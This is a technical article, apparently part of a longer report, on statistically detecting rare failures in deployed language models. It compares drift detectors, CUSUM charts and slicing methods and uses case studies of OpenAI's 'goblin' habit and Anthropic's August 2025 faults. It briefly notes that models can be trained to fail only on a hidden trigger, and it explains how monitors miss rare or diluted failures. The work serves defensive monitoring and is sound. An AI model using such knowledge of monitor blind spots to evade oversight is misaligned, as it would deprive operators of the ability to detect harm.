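Published tests of these detectors mostly use streams with errors in at least several per cent of examples, which are easier conditions than sparse errors. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet, 2017) tested a dozen or so detectors on artificial streams of 100,000 examples with 10% noise in the labels. A signal counted as correct if it came within 250 examples of an abrupt change or 1,000 examples of a gradual one. The table shows averages for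 four of the detectors, paired with a Hoeffding tree. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when it differs too much from the newer part.

| Detector | Abrupt changes found, of 4 (Sine1) | False alarms (Sine1) | Gradual changes found, of 3 (LED) | False alarms (LED) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 0.22 | 33.9 | 0.66 | 6.0 |
| DDM | 3.36 | 3.3 | 2.97 | 0.3 |
| RDDM | 4.00 | 4.7 | 2.98 | 0.6 |
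| ADWIN | 4.00 | 7.3 | 2.40 | 475 |

EDDM raised about one false alarm per 450 errors on Sine1. That rate would be within a budget of one per 100 failures, but EDDM detected almost none of the real changes. Some of its false alarms were probably late detections, since a signal after the time limit also counts as false.

Old gaps between errors outweigh new ones, which can explain the misses. To signal a change, EDDM needs nearly a third as many new errors as old ones. After more than about 800 old errors, it could not signal within 250 examples even if the classifier got every one wrong. The classifier makes 800 errors in fewer than 6,000 examples, and the changes are 20,000 examples apart, so it passes that count well before the next change.

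In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022), Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers after a signal, so their set-up is closer to a language model with fixed weights. They divided each stream into batches and recorded which ones each detector flagged. On three artificial datasets with balanced classes and no noise, DDM and EDDM missed the abrupt change in all ten random versions of each dataset. ADWIN flagged the right batch every time and raised no false alarms.

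EDDM did the opposite on real data. In the Australian electricity records, it flagged the week in which the market changed, but also every week before it. DDM had no false alarms there with three of the five classifiers, but flagged every week with the other two. On flight-delay data, nearly every combination of an error-based detector and a classifier flagged all the days without drift. These false-alarm rates are coarse because the flight data had only two days without drift, Wednesday and Thursday, and the electricity data had about two such weeks.

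*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested the detectors on 40 artificial streams of 20,000 examples. At default settings, EDDM raised a false alarm in all of them, DDM in 65% and ADWIN in 18%. ADWIN also missed 60% of the changes on one type of stream. None of the other settings Oda tried for DDM and EDDM eliminated false alarms on stable streams. The paper promotes a rival method, and 40 runs are not many, but the result for EDDM agrees with the noise calculation.

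A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the model it monitors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran DDM on one type of artificial stream with three different classifiers. It averaged about 1,400 examples between false alarms with a Hoeffding tree, 23,000 with an adaptive version of the tree and 238,000 with naive Bayes. DDM missed 40% to 80% of the changes. ADWIN's intervals varied less, from about 4,400 to 9,700 examples. A false-alarm rate from a published test therefore may not hold for another model.

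### Moving averages with a chosen false-alarm rate

Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, set out to let the user choose the false-alarm rate. They point out that five signals in 500 observations mean little if the detector raises a false alarm every 100 observations anyway. Their exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart updates a value Z after every output:

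Z_t = (1 − λ)·Z_(t−1) + λ·X_t

X_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how quickly the chart forgets. A second, unweighted average p̂ estimates the baseline. The chart signals when Z exceeds p̂ by L standard deviations of Z, where that standard deviation soon settles at:

σ_Z = √(p̂(1 − p̂)·λ/(2 − λ))

Ross and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2. They used simulations to find the limit L that gives one false alarm per 100, 400 or 1,000 observations, and fitted a formula to each set of results. The printed formula for one per 1,000 must contain a mistake, because at an error rate of 10% it gives a smaller L than the formula for one per 100.

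The simulations covered error rates of 1% and above, and the chart does not work at 1 in 100,000. At that rate, σ_Z is about 0.001, and the formula for one false alarm per 400 observations gives an L of about 4, so the chart signals at Z ≈ 0.004. A single failure lifts Z to at least 0.2, about 190 standard deviations above the baseline, so the chart, like DDM, would signal at every failure.

With λ = 0.2, the chart's memory is too short for failures this sparse. An output loses most of its weight within about ten further outputs, but failures are 10,000 outputs apart even after the rise. Setting λ to 1 in 50,000 fixes this. The chart then works like a tally in which each failure starts with a weight of 1, which halves every 35,000 outputs. If the operator acts only when the tally exceeds 3, action requires at least four failures fairly close together.

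A rough calculation that assumes independent failures gives this rule about one false alarm per 10 million outputs at the baseline rate. Once the failure rate rises to 1 in 10,000, the rule takes about 40,000 outputs, or four failures, to signal. It therefore keeps false alarms within the budget and takes less than half as long as the single-gap rule.

That speed depends on the size of the rise. If the failure rate only doubled, the same chart would take roughly 800,000 outputs to signal. It also depends on knowing the baseline failure rate. An estimate based on 30 failures has a standard error of 18%, and if the true baseline is higher than the estimate, false alarms come more often than planned.

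### Windows of recent outputs

A detector can also limit its memory by looking only at a window of recent outputs. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet propose one that signals when accuracy in the window falls too far below the best window so far. A formula known as McDiarmid's inequality sets the permitted fall. For a window of n equally weighted outputs, it is:

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

δ is the accepted probability of a fall this large occurring by chance, which Pesaranghader and colleagues set to one in a million. With a window of 100 outputs, the largest they used, accuracy must fall by 26 percentage points to trigger an alarm. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 with the same formula would require a window of about 850 million outputs.

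The formula requires such a long window because it allows for results as variable as coin tosses, and sparse failures vary much less. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance, so with the same δ it needs a window of only about 136,000 outputs, which would contain about 14 failures after the rise. This makes it thousands of times faster than the formula for sparse failures. Pesaranghader and colleagues say that detectors built on Bernstein's inequality may be slower because it is conservative, which may be true when errors are frequent.

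The threshold is still stricter than an operator needs. If the failure rate had not changed, the chance of 14 failures in a given stretch of 136,000 outputs would be less than one in a billion. A threshold based on the exact distribution of failure counts could signal sooner while staying within the budget.

ADWIN chooses its own window length and, in its usual form, accounts for variance, so it should cope with sparse failures better than a detector with a short fixed window. But when Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues made one class twice as common as the other, ADWIN raised no false alarms but signalled drift late, with a delay equal to about 80% of the number of test batches. HDDM_W, a weighted detector based on a bound like McDiarmid's, flagged every batch. At a higher imbalance, no detector they tested identified any drift in their artificial data. On the electricity data, however, several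 detectors flagged the right week despite an imbalance of about 1 to 6, and the researchers conclude that the effect of imbalance remains unclear.

Class imbalance also differs from sparse errors. A detector's noise depends on how many failures it has to work with, and that number can't be inferred from class balance, since a model can fail often on imbalanced data or very rarely on balanced data.

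### Thresholds set on an operator's own data

False-alarm rates do not carry over from one model to another, so an operator has to set thresholds on data from the model in question. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that could be used for this. They shuffle a real stream to remove any existing changes, insert an artificial change at a known point, and count correct and false signals. To avoid settings that suit only one dataset, they tune each detector on all the datasets except the one they test it on. These settings worked significantly better than the defaults.

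SEED and STEPD, which compare recent results with earlier ones, were among the best of the 14 detectors tested. An operator could follow the same procedure with stored outputs by adding extra failures from a chosen point onwards. At very low failure rates, the operator would need many millions of stored outputs or would have to simulate the whole stream.

Shuffling also removes the clustering of real failures. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) measures the effect on detectors that track each class's error rates separately. Thresholds that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on shuffled data gave rates of 68% to 99% on two streams in their original order. Some of these alarms reflected real changes in the inputs, though not the kind the detectors were meant to find, and some came from dependence between neighbouring examples. Setting the thresholds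 on streams in their original order eliminated the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to find deliberately inserted errors.

The budget calculation for the slow EWMA chart also assumes that failures are independent. If one user's session produces four failures in a row, the tally crosses its limit even though the underlying rate is unchanged. Counting at most one failure per session would remove the most obvious bursts.

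### Detectors that watch the inputs

An operator could also watch the inputs instead of waiting for failures, since every request supplies an input. Small samples cause false alarms here too. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches from an unchanging set of census records and tested them with the population stability index, which compares histograms. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 a day, it raised one on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more, on almost none.

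A busy language model easily receives 200 inputs a day, so this kind of noise is manageable. But a rare trigger barely changes the overall mix of inputs. If a trigger goes from 1 in 1,000 inputs to 1 in 100, the failure rate rises tenfold, but the average number of such inputs in a batch of 200 only rises from 0.2 to 2. Input monitoring also misses failures caused by changes in the model itself. In Oda's tests, a detector that only compared old inputs with new ones found the shifts in the inputs but missed every change in the relation between inputs and answers.

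### Detectors for rare classes

Researchers working on imbalanced data have developed detectors that monitor the rare class separately. These detectors usually track recall, the share of rare-class examples that the classifier identifies correctly. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (2015) gives the example of a factory where recall for defective products falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and DDM does not detect the change.

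If 1% of products are defective, that fall raises the overall error rate by half a percentage point, say from 5% to 5.5%. After 10,000 examples at 5%, DDM's drift level is about 5.65%. The running error rate rises toward 5.5% but stays below it, so DDM never signals drift except by chance.

DDM-OCI, a version of DDM for imbalanced classes, applies a similar test to the recall of the rare class. It finds such changes, but according to the 2015 paper it raises false alarms "quickly and frequently". Yu and colleagues trace this to a mismatch in the formula. DDM-OCI tracks recall with a moving average that gives older examples less weight, but it calculates the standard deviation as if the average weighted all t examples so far equally. The assumed standard deviation keeps shrinking as t grows while the real one levels off, so ordinary variation repeatedly crosses the drift level. If each new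 example gets a weight of 0.1, for instance, the real standard deviation after 1,000 examples is about seven times the assumed one.

Linear Four Rates corrects this by simulating the moving average's behavior to set its thresholds. It monitors recall and precision for both classes. Yu and colleagues add a second test that checks each suspected change before the detector reports it.

These detectors need a classifier that can recognise the rare class. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) tested DDM-OCI on streams with nine common examples for each rare one. When the classifier made no correction for the imbalance, DDM-OCI detected none of the changes in some tests. Recall was as low as zero on two of the datasets, so there was no drop for DDM-OCI to detect. Counting rare examples more heavily in training raised recall and could make detection easier,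 but this doesn't help when a model's weights are already fixed.

When one class is rare, it is also hard to interpret a detector that reports few or no changes. In *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a drift detector found no changes in one nearly stable dataset and one change in another, which the researchers think was probably a by-product of the imbalance. On four other datasets it found between 45 and 76 changes. The first two datasets may be stable, or they may have too few informative errors to reveal a change.

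For a language model, the equivalent of recall could be the share of dangerous requests that it refuses. Tracking this share separately keeps ordinary mistakes from hiding a change in it. But failures are still just as rare, so collecting 30 of them takes as long as before.

Recall can also stay constant while failures rise enough for users to notice. If dangerous requests become ten times as common and the model still refuses 99% of them, recall is unchanged but the number of failures rises tenfold. An operator who monitors recall therefore also has to track how often such requests arrive.

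## Failures that appear only for particular inputs

An operator may want to count dangerous requests separately from other inputs. Many failures depend on something narrower, such as one language, one file format or an unusual combination of topics. When the inputs that trigger a failure are rare, a monitor that covers all traffic at once can miss it among the ordinary failures.

### Dilution

If a share q of inputs contains the trigger and the model starts to fail on a fraction f of those inputs, the overall failure rate rises by only q × f, because the other inputs are unaffected.

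If a trigger occurs in 1 of every 100,000 inputs and a model begins to fail on half of the inputs that contain it, the model produces 0.5 more failures per 100,000 outputs. With a baseline of 1 failure per 100,000, the overall rate rises only to 1.5 per 100,000, even though a user who sends a triggered input now has a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer.

An operator could tune a CUSUM chart, which adds up evidence for a higher failure rate, to exactly this rise and to the budget of one false alarm per 10 million outputs. The chart would signal after about 23 failures on average, or 1.5 million outputs. About 15 of those failures would have happened anyway and about 8 would come from the trigger, so someone would still have to work out which are which. A common shortcut estimates the delay by dividing the logarithm of the budget (100 baseline failures) by the average evidence per failure.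 It overestimates the delay here, giving 64 failures, or 4.3 million outputs, because it is accurate only when false alarms are far rarer.

The operator could instead monitor only the triggered inputs. One arrives in every 100,000 outputs and half of them fail, so two failures would take about four triggered inputs, or 400,000 outputs. At the old failure rate, triggered inputs would produce one failure in 10 billion outputs. The first failure is therefore already strong evidence of a change, and waiting for the second mainly guards against a labelling mistake.

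In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) measured dilution on artificial loan applications. They trained a small decision tree to predict which loans would be approved, then gradually changed the approval rule for a single subgroup, such as applicants within certain ranges of age and salary. The subgroups covered between 1% and 100% of the data. For each subgroup size, they ran 100 streams of 200,000 applications, and half of the streams had no change.

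DDM, EDDM and two related detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, but none was satisfactory below that. With smaller subgroups, the detectors missed more of the changes but did not raise more false alarms. EDDM kept missing changes at subgroup sizes where DDM had improved. In one example with a 2% subgroup, overall accuracy fell by about 2% while accuracy within the subgroup fell to zero.

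These conditions were fairly favorable to the detectors, since the researchers had tuned each one on the same kind of data, and even the smallest subgroup was a thousand times as common as the trigger in the example above. But the researchers had also added noise to the applications, which made detection harder by causing the classifier to make many ordinary errors. Whether a fault shows up depends on how large q × f is relative to the baseline, so a small fault is easier to notice when the baseline is low.

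Ordinary software monitoring is even less likely to find such a fault. It tracks error messages, response times and availability. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a language model can pass all three checks while giving one group of users systematically wrong answers.

### The price of watching many slices

An operator rarely knows the trigger in advance and has to watch many slices of the traffic, each of which can produce false alarms. Suppose the operator divides the traffic into equal slices, gives each one a CUSUM chart, and allows at most one false alarm per 10 million outputs across all the charts. The next table shows how long the charts take to detect the fault from the example if all the triggered inputs fall into one slice and that slice's chart is tuned to the rise the fault causes. In the last column, the operator already knows which slice to watch and applies the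 whole false-alarm allowance to its chart.

| Number of slices | Rise in the affected slice's failure rate | Average lag, watching all slices | Average lag, right slice known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 1.5 million outputs (23 failures) | 1.5 million outputs |
| 10 | 6-fold | 850,000 outputs (5 failures) | 470,000 outputs |
| 100 | 51-fold | 550,000 outputs (3 failures) | 200,000 outputs |
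| 1,000 | 501-fold | 400,000 outputs (2 failures) | 200,000 outputs |

Dividing the traffic into 100 slices cuts the lag by almost two-thirds, even though the charts share one budget. Not knowing which of the 100 slices to watch adds about 350,000 outputs to the lag.

That lag grows slowly with the number of slices. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) study detectors that signal when the evidence for a change, measured as a likelihood ratio, passes a threshold. To monitor K streams instead of one, Dandapanthula and Ramdas multiply the threshold by K. After a change, the logarithm of the evidence grows by roughly the same amount with each observation, so the lag increases only in proportion to the logarithm of K.

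In a simulation of 100 streams of random numbers, the mean of some streams shifted by half a standard deviation. With no adjustment for the number of streams, 97% of the runs without any change produced a false alarm within 400 observations. Multiplying the threshold by 100 reduced this to 3.1%. When 10 streams changed, the higher threshold increased the average time to identify 80% of them from 61 to 104 observations. Multiplying the threshold by 100 raises its natural logarithm by 4.6, and each observation contributes 0.125 towards that on average, which predicts 37 extra observations, close to the 43 in the simulation.

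Dandapanthula and Ramdas also tested a rule that lowers the threshold when several streams show evidence at once. It took 85 observations when 10 streams changed and 77 when 50 did. This could help an operator when a faulty software version affects many slices, but not when a trigger is confined to one slice. Slices of real traffic usually overlap, since every conversation has a language, a topic and a customer. Neither rule requires independent streams, as long as each detector remains valid given the data from all the others.

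For rare failures, adjusting for K slices raises the evidence required by a modest amount, the logarithm of K. In a slice that contains only triggered inputs, each failure is 50,000 times as likely with the fault as without it, so two failures in four inputs are enough to pass a threshold adjusted for hundreds of thousands of slices.

This calculation assumes that the slice's normal failure rate is known, but a thin slice has too few inputs to establish it. A slice that receives one input per 100,000 outputs has only 100 inputs after 10 million outputs. If none of them failed, the operator can be fairly confident only that the slice's failure rate is below about 3%. If the rate is really 1%, perhaps because the slice consists of unusually hard questions, the chance of two failures in four inputs is about 0.06%. Among 10,000 such slices, about six would show this pattern at any given time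 even if nothing were wrong.

If a slice has too little data for its own baseline, the operator can borrow one from the whole stream or from a larger slice that contains it. But if the smaller slice has always failed more often than the rest, its chart will raise an alarm about an old problem. That alarm may still be useful, but it isn't evidence of a change.

### Slices chosen in advance

The simplest slices are those the operator defines in advance, such as languages, customers or product settings. The operator can compare each one with its long history, and everyone understands what an alarm refers to. These slices help only if the failure's trigger matches one of them.

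OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless failure concentrated in a small share of traffic. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, the company checked its verbal habits and found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time. Use of the word rose again after GPT-5.4 came out, and a second analysis compared users by the personality they had selected for the chatbot. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

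OpenAI used the slice to find the cause, a reward used in training the Nerdy personality that favoured metaphors with creatures in them. But during training, mentions had also risen by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions. GPT-5.5 never had this personality and used the words even more than GPT-5.4. A monitor restricted to Nerdy responses would have stopped detecting the habit when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, even though the habit continued.

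This failure was also easy to count, because a text search finds every mention of the word "goblin". For most harmful outputs, someone has to judge each answer before calculating a failure rate for any slice.

### Searching for the worst group

A program can also generate the slices. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, de Alfaro and two colleagues, 2024) presents DriftInspector, which forms a slice from every combination of attributes that covers at least 1% of the training data. In a set of census records, one slice is women under 36 who work in the private sector. DriftInspector formed 192,099 overlapping slices from the census records and 26,597 from CelebA, a collection of annotated photographs of celebrities. It compares recent accuracy in each slice with accuracy in a reference period, and signals drift if the difference exceeds five standard errors in any slice.

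The researchers tested DriftInspector by picking a group at random and corrupting some of its data. They flipped the correct answers in the census records and blurred the images in the photographs. The table shows the share of these changes that DriftInspector and three detectors without slices each missed, averaged over groups of many sizes.

| Detector | Changes missed, census records | Changes missed, photographs |
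|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.8% |
| DDM | 25.3% | 12.1% |
| ADWIN | 45.4% | 24.3% |
| HDDM | 45.6% | 20.8% |

The advantage came from small groups, as all the methods did well once the change affected 10% of the data or more. In streams without a change, DriftInspector raised false alarms in 1.6% of the census streams and none of the photograph streams, even though it makes up to 192,099 comparisons. False alarms were rare mostly because the method requires a difference of five standard errors, which occurs by chance only about once in 1.7 million comparisons when the noise is normally distributed.

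DriftInspector had a low false-alarm rate on some datasets, but on LED, an artificial stream of noisy digits, it raised a false alarm in 45% of the streams without a change, compared with 3% for ADWIN. Two of the other detectors that don't use slices had even higher rates, so slicing may not be the main reason for the false alarms.

This test would have much more trouble detecting sparse failures. If a slice had no failures in its reference period, it would need 27 in a recent period of the same length to exceed five standard errors. In one of the 100 slices from the earlier example, reaching 27 failures would take more than 5 million outputs, over three times as many as a CUSUM chart on the undivided stream would need. Searching many groups could still work if each group had a test designed for small counts.

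The 1% minimum also prevents a trigger found in 1 of 100,000 inputs from forming its own group. Lowering the minimum enough to include it would multiply the number of combinations and leave most of them nearly empty.

After a signal, someone has to read the ranked list of affected groups. In one test, Giobergia and de Alfaro blurred the photographs of young people with wavy hair, lipstick and big lips, which made up 7.5% of the test images. That exact group ranked 17th, but many of the groups above it were narrower versions of it, for instance with heavy make-up added. A person comparing the top entries would probably spot what they had in common.

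### Clustering the inputs

Inputs can be grouped by attributes such as age and hair colour only if someone has recorded them, and free-text prompts come with no such attributes. Slice discovery methods instead use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each input so that similar inputs lie close together, and look for regions where errors are concentrated. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) explains that these methods are attractive because nobody has to guess in advance which kind of input will fail.

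*Domino* (2022) presents one of these methods and a way to score them on groups that the researchers already know about. The measure, precision-at-10, counts how many of the ten inputs that a method ranks as most likely to belong to a slice are in the failing group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses the same measure to compare a newer method with Domino and several others. A perfect score is very hard to reach when the trigger is very rare. If a trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 inputs, a million stored inputs would contain only about ten with that trigger, and the method would have to find every one.

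A high score doesn't mean that the method has found the whole failing group, so *CB-SLICE* also measures what proportion of that group ends up in the matching slice. The distinction matters when people name what they have found. Suppose an algorithm gathers eight failures and a reader labels them "visa applications". *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns, citing earlier research, that models often do not underperform on the whole group that such a label describes. The algorithm chose those eight inputs partly because they failed, and thousands of other visa questions may have received good answers.

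An operator can check this by collecting new inputs that fit the description and measuring their failure rate. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* introduces SemSlicer for the first step, finding all the inputs that match a written criterion. Its developers regard slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and SemSlicer as a way to test them. This suggests running discovery on stored failures after an alarm, then adding any confirmed group to the list of fixed slices.

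Clusters can also serve as slices for continuous monitoring, but the same trigger may appear in several of them. For example, a strange string of characters could appear in prompts about cooking, law and programming. If the triggered inputs in the earlier example were spread evenly over ten of the 100 slices, each of those ten would have a triggered failure only once in 2 million outputs. The chart for the whole stream, at 1.5 million outputs, would usually signal first. An overall chart is therefore worth running alongside the slice charts, with its own share of the false-alarm budget.

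### Watching the mix of inputs

Input monitors can't detect the fault in the earlier example, however much data they use, because the trigger is as common after the model begins to fail as it was before. Developers or attackers can also train a model to fail only when a trigger is present, and ordinary traffic may not contain that trigger until someone uses it.

If the share of inputs containing the trigger rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the population stability index rises to only about 0.0002, even if the trigger happens to have its own bar in the histogram. A common alarm level is 0.2. Counting the triggered inputs would work far better, provided the operator knows which inputs to count. At 100,000 inputs a day, the count would rise from about one a day to about ten.

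Input monitors are most useful when a new kind of input arrives, for example when a partner company connects the model to a new product. Suppose the new inputs make up 1% of traffic and the model fails on 1 in 1,000 of them. At 100,000 outputs a day, 1,000 would come from new inputs and one of those would be a failure, doubling the baseline rate of one a day. A CUSUM chart on the failures, tuned to detect a doubling, would take about a week to signal. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs could signal on the first day.

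That early signal alone doesn't show whether the model handles the new inputs badly. Most new kinds of input are probably harmless, and a popular service receives them all the time. The operator still has to test the model on them, and at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Three days of traffic would supply that many, so if somebody checks every answer, the operator could confirm the problem in about half the time the chart takes to signal it.

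### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

The routing fault that degraded some of Claude's answers in August 2025 was one of three overlapping faults. Anthropic has published shares and dates for the routing fault, but mostly dates for the other two.

| Fault | Start | Known extent | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September, and on all platforms by 18 September |
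| Wrong characters in answers, such as Thai or Chinese in reply to an English prompt | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, share not published | 2 September |
| A compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, share not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after weeks of complaints. It fixed the fault that produced wrong characters on 2 September and the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the routing fault began. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing fault was far rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock.

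Anthropic gives several reasons why its routine evaluations missed these failures. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass a test. The evaluations were noisy, and the company did not run them continuously on its public systems. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change that worsened the routing fault, but nobody connected the two at first because the change looked routine.

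Dilution probably also contributed. Anthropic does not say how many of the misrouted requests got a worse answer. If one in ten did, the overall share of bad answers in early August would have risen by 0.08 percentage points, which a noisy evaluation could hardly detect. Comparing server types would have grouped those answers together, and the share of bad answers in that group would have risen by ten percentage points.

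The wrong characters would have been even easier to isolate. Thai script should almost never appear in an answer to an English prompt unless the user asks for it, so even a handful of cases is suspicious. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The compiler bug shows the risk of relying on slices of the input text. Whether it occurred depended on the number of requests a chip handled together, on what operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, so no division by language or topic would have separated the failures. Slices based on the model version, hardware and software settings would have been more likely to separate them, and recording these details doesn't require anyone to read a private conversation.

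Even then, an operator has to think of the right setting. In the Claude Code episode of spring 2026, the bug that affected only long-idle sessions made the tool forget its earlier reasoning. It got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A change in how the program displayed that reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A chart of failures by idle time would have shown the pattern, but Anthropic had little reason to keep one before the bug appeared.

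## Control charts designed for rare events

The CUSUM charts used for slices come from statistical process control. An operator using this kind of chart, unlike one using DDM or EDDM, chooses an average run length and then calculates the threshold that produces it.

### The g-chart and the t-chart

A g-chart plots the number of cases from one event to the next, with one point per event. For a deployed model, each point is the gap between two failures. The centre line is the average gap x̄, and the usual control limits lie three standard deviations above and below it:

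x̄ ± 3√(x̄(x̄ + 1))

Limits set three standard deviations from the average suit bell-shaped measurements, which fall outside them about three times in a thousand. Gaps between failures are heavily skewed, and their standard deviation is about as large as their mean, so the lower limit is about −2x̄, or −200,000 outputs in the standing example. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* sets this limit to zero because no gap can be negative. A rise in the failure rate shortens the gaps, but they can never fall below the limit, so this chart can never signal a rise.

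The chart can signal an improvement. Suppose a fault has raised the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 and engineers believe they have fixed it. The upper limit for the gap between failures is about 40,000 outputs. A gap that long has a 1.8% chance of occurring if the fix did nothing, and a 67% chance if it restored the old rate of 1 in 100,000. The operator does not have to wait for the next failure, because the chart can signal after 40,000 outputs without one.

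The t-chart plots the time between events instead of the number of cases. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* raises each time to the power 1/3.6, which makes the distribution nearly symmetric, sets three-sigma limits on that scale and converts them back. The lower limit is now above zero but tiny. If failures are a day apart on average, two would have to occur within about five seconds of each other to fall below it. Even after a tenfold rise in failures, only about one gap in 1,700 would be that short. The t-chart also reacts to traffic, because if a service doubles its daily outputs, the average time between failures halves even though the failure rate per output is the same. For a deployed model, it is better to count the outputs between failures.

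Setting the limit directly from the distribution of gaps solves the g-chart's problem. A limit of 1,000 outputs gives the single-gap rule from the first section, which stays within the false-alarm budget and detects a tenfold rise in the failure rate after an average of 10.5 failures, or 105,000 outputs.

A simple way to use more of the data is to look at several gaps in a row. Woodall's *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* describes the sets method, developed in 1978 for monitoring birth defects, which signals when a chosen number of successive gaps are all shorter than a fixed length. In the running example, three gaps in a row under 26,700 outputs would occur by chance about once per 100 failures. After a tenfold rise in the failure rate, this rule signals after about 3.2 failures, three times faster than the single-gap rule. Its weakness is that one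 long gap resets the count, however short the earlier gaps were.

### A running sum of evidence

A CUSUM chart uses the length of every gap. It keeps a sum S of the evidence that the failure rate has risen from the baseline p0 to some higher rate p1, and updates it after each output:

S = max(0, S + w)

- after a failure, w = ln(p1/p0)
- after a clean output, w = ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

The step w is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the latest output's probability at the failure rate p1 divided by its probability at p0. With p0 at 1 in 100,000 and p1 at 1 in 10,000, each failure adds 2.30 and each clean output subtracts about 0.00009. About 25,600 clean outputs therefore cancel one failure.

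At the baseline rate, the sum would fall by 9.0 over an average gap between failures, so it usually returns to zero before the next failure. After the rate rises, the sum falls by only 0.90 over an average gap, for a net gain of 1.40 per failure.

The floor at zero prevents a long good record from delaying the detection of a new fault. Without it, 100 failures at the baseline rate would take the sum to about −670, and after a tenfold rise in the failure rate, it would take almost 480 more failures to bring the sum back to zero. Woodall notes that health researchers call this build-up "credit" and industrial statisticians call it "inertia". With the floor, the chart's lag does not grow with the length of its history, as EDDM's does.

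*SPC Charts for Rare Events* gives the chart's steps in terms of an odds ratio, which is nearly equal to p1/p0 when failures are rare. Its formula for clean cases has a minus sign where there should be a plus, so code copied from it would increase the sum with every clean output.

### Setting the threshold

According to a standard result, a threshold of h gives an average run length of at least e^h updates, so a threshold of ln(100), or 4.6, gives at least 100 updates. If the chart updates once per failure, adding 2.30, subtracting the whole preceding gap and only then applying the floor, this means an average of at least 100 failures between false alarms. If the chart updates after every output, the result guarantees an average of only 100 outputs between false alarms.

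The two versions differ because they apply the floor at different points. During a long gap, the sum on the per-output chart stops at zero, and the next failure raises it to 2.30. On the per-failure chart, the long gap cancels that failure's increase and the sum stays at zero. The per-output sum is therefore always higher by one failure's step, so that chart needs a threshold 2.30 higher to behave the same way.

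The next table gives average run lengths for a per-output chart that starts at zero, calculated for independent failures.

| Threshold | Outputs per false alarm, at 1 in 100,000 | Average lag after the rise to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 920,000 (9 failures) | 24,000 outputs (2.4 failures) |
| 4.61 | 3.8 million (38 failures) | 34,000 outputs (3.4 failures) |
| 5.84 | 10 million (100 failures) | 40,000 outputs (4.0 failures) |
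| 6.91 | 33 million (330 failures) | 49,000 outputs (4.9 failures) |

A threshold of 4.61 gives 38 failures between false alarms, well short of the target, so the operator needs a threshold of 5.84. The per-failure version with a threshold of 4.61 corresponds to the last row. It meets its guarantee of at least 100 failures between false alarms but is more conservative than necessary.

*SPC Charts for Rare Events* uses a default threshold of 3.50, which suits charts designed to detect a doubling of the failure rate. On a chart designed to detect a tenfold rise, each failure adds more than three times as much to the sum. With the same threshold, that chart would raise an alarm if a second failure came within about 12,000 outputs of the first, which often happens by chance. The threshold therefore has to be chosen for the size of rise the chart is designed to detect.

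Dividing the threshold by the average gain of 1.40 per failure gives an estimated lag of 3.3 failures for a threshold of 4.61 and 4.2 for 5.84, close to the exact values. The estimate leaves out two effects that nearly cancel. The last failure usually carries the sum past the threshold, which lengthens the lag, while the floor keeps clean outputs before the first failure from lowering the sum, which shortens it.

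*CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* (Bourke, 2021) tabulates detection lags for nine sizes of rate increase and ten run lengths (the number of failures between false alarms). The results apply to baseline rates of up to about 0.5%. For a tenfold increase and a run length of 100 failures, the lag is 4.0 failures if the increase begins at a random moment and 2.9 if it begins immediately after a failure.

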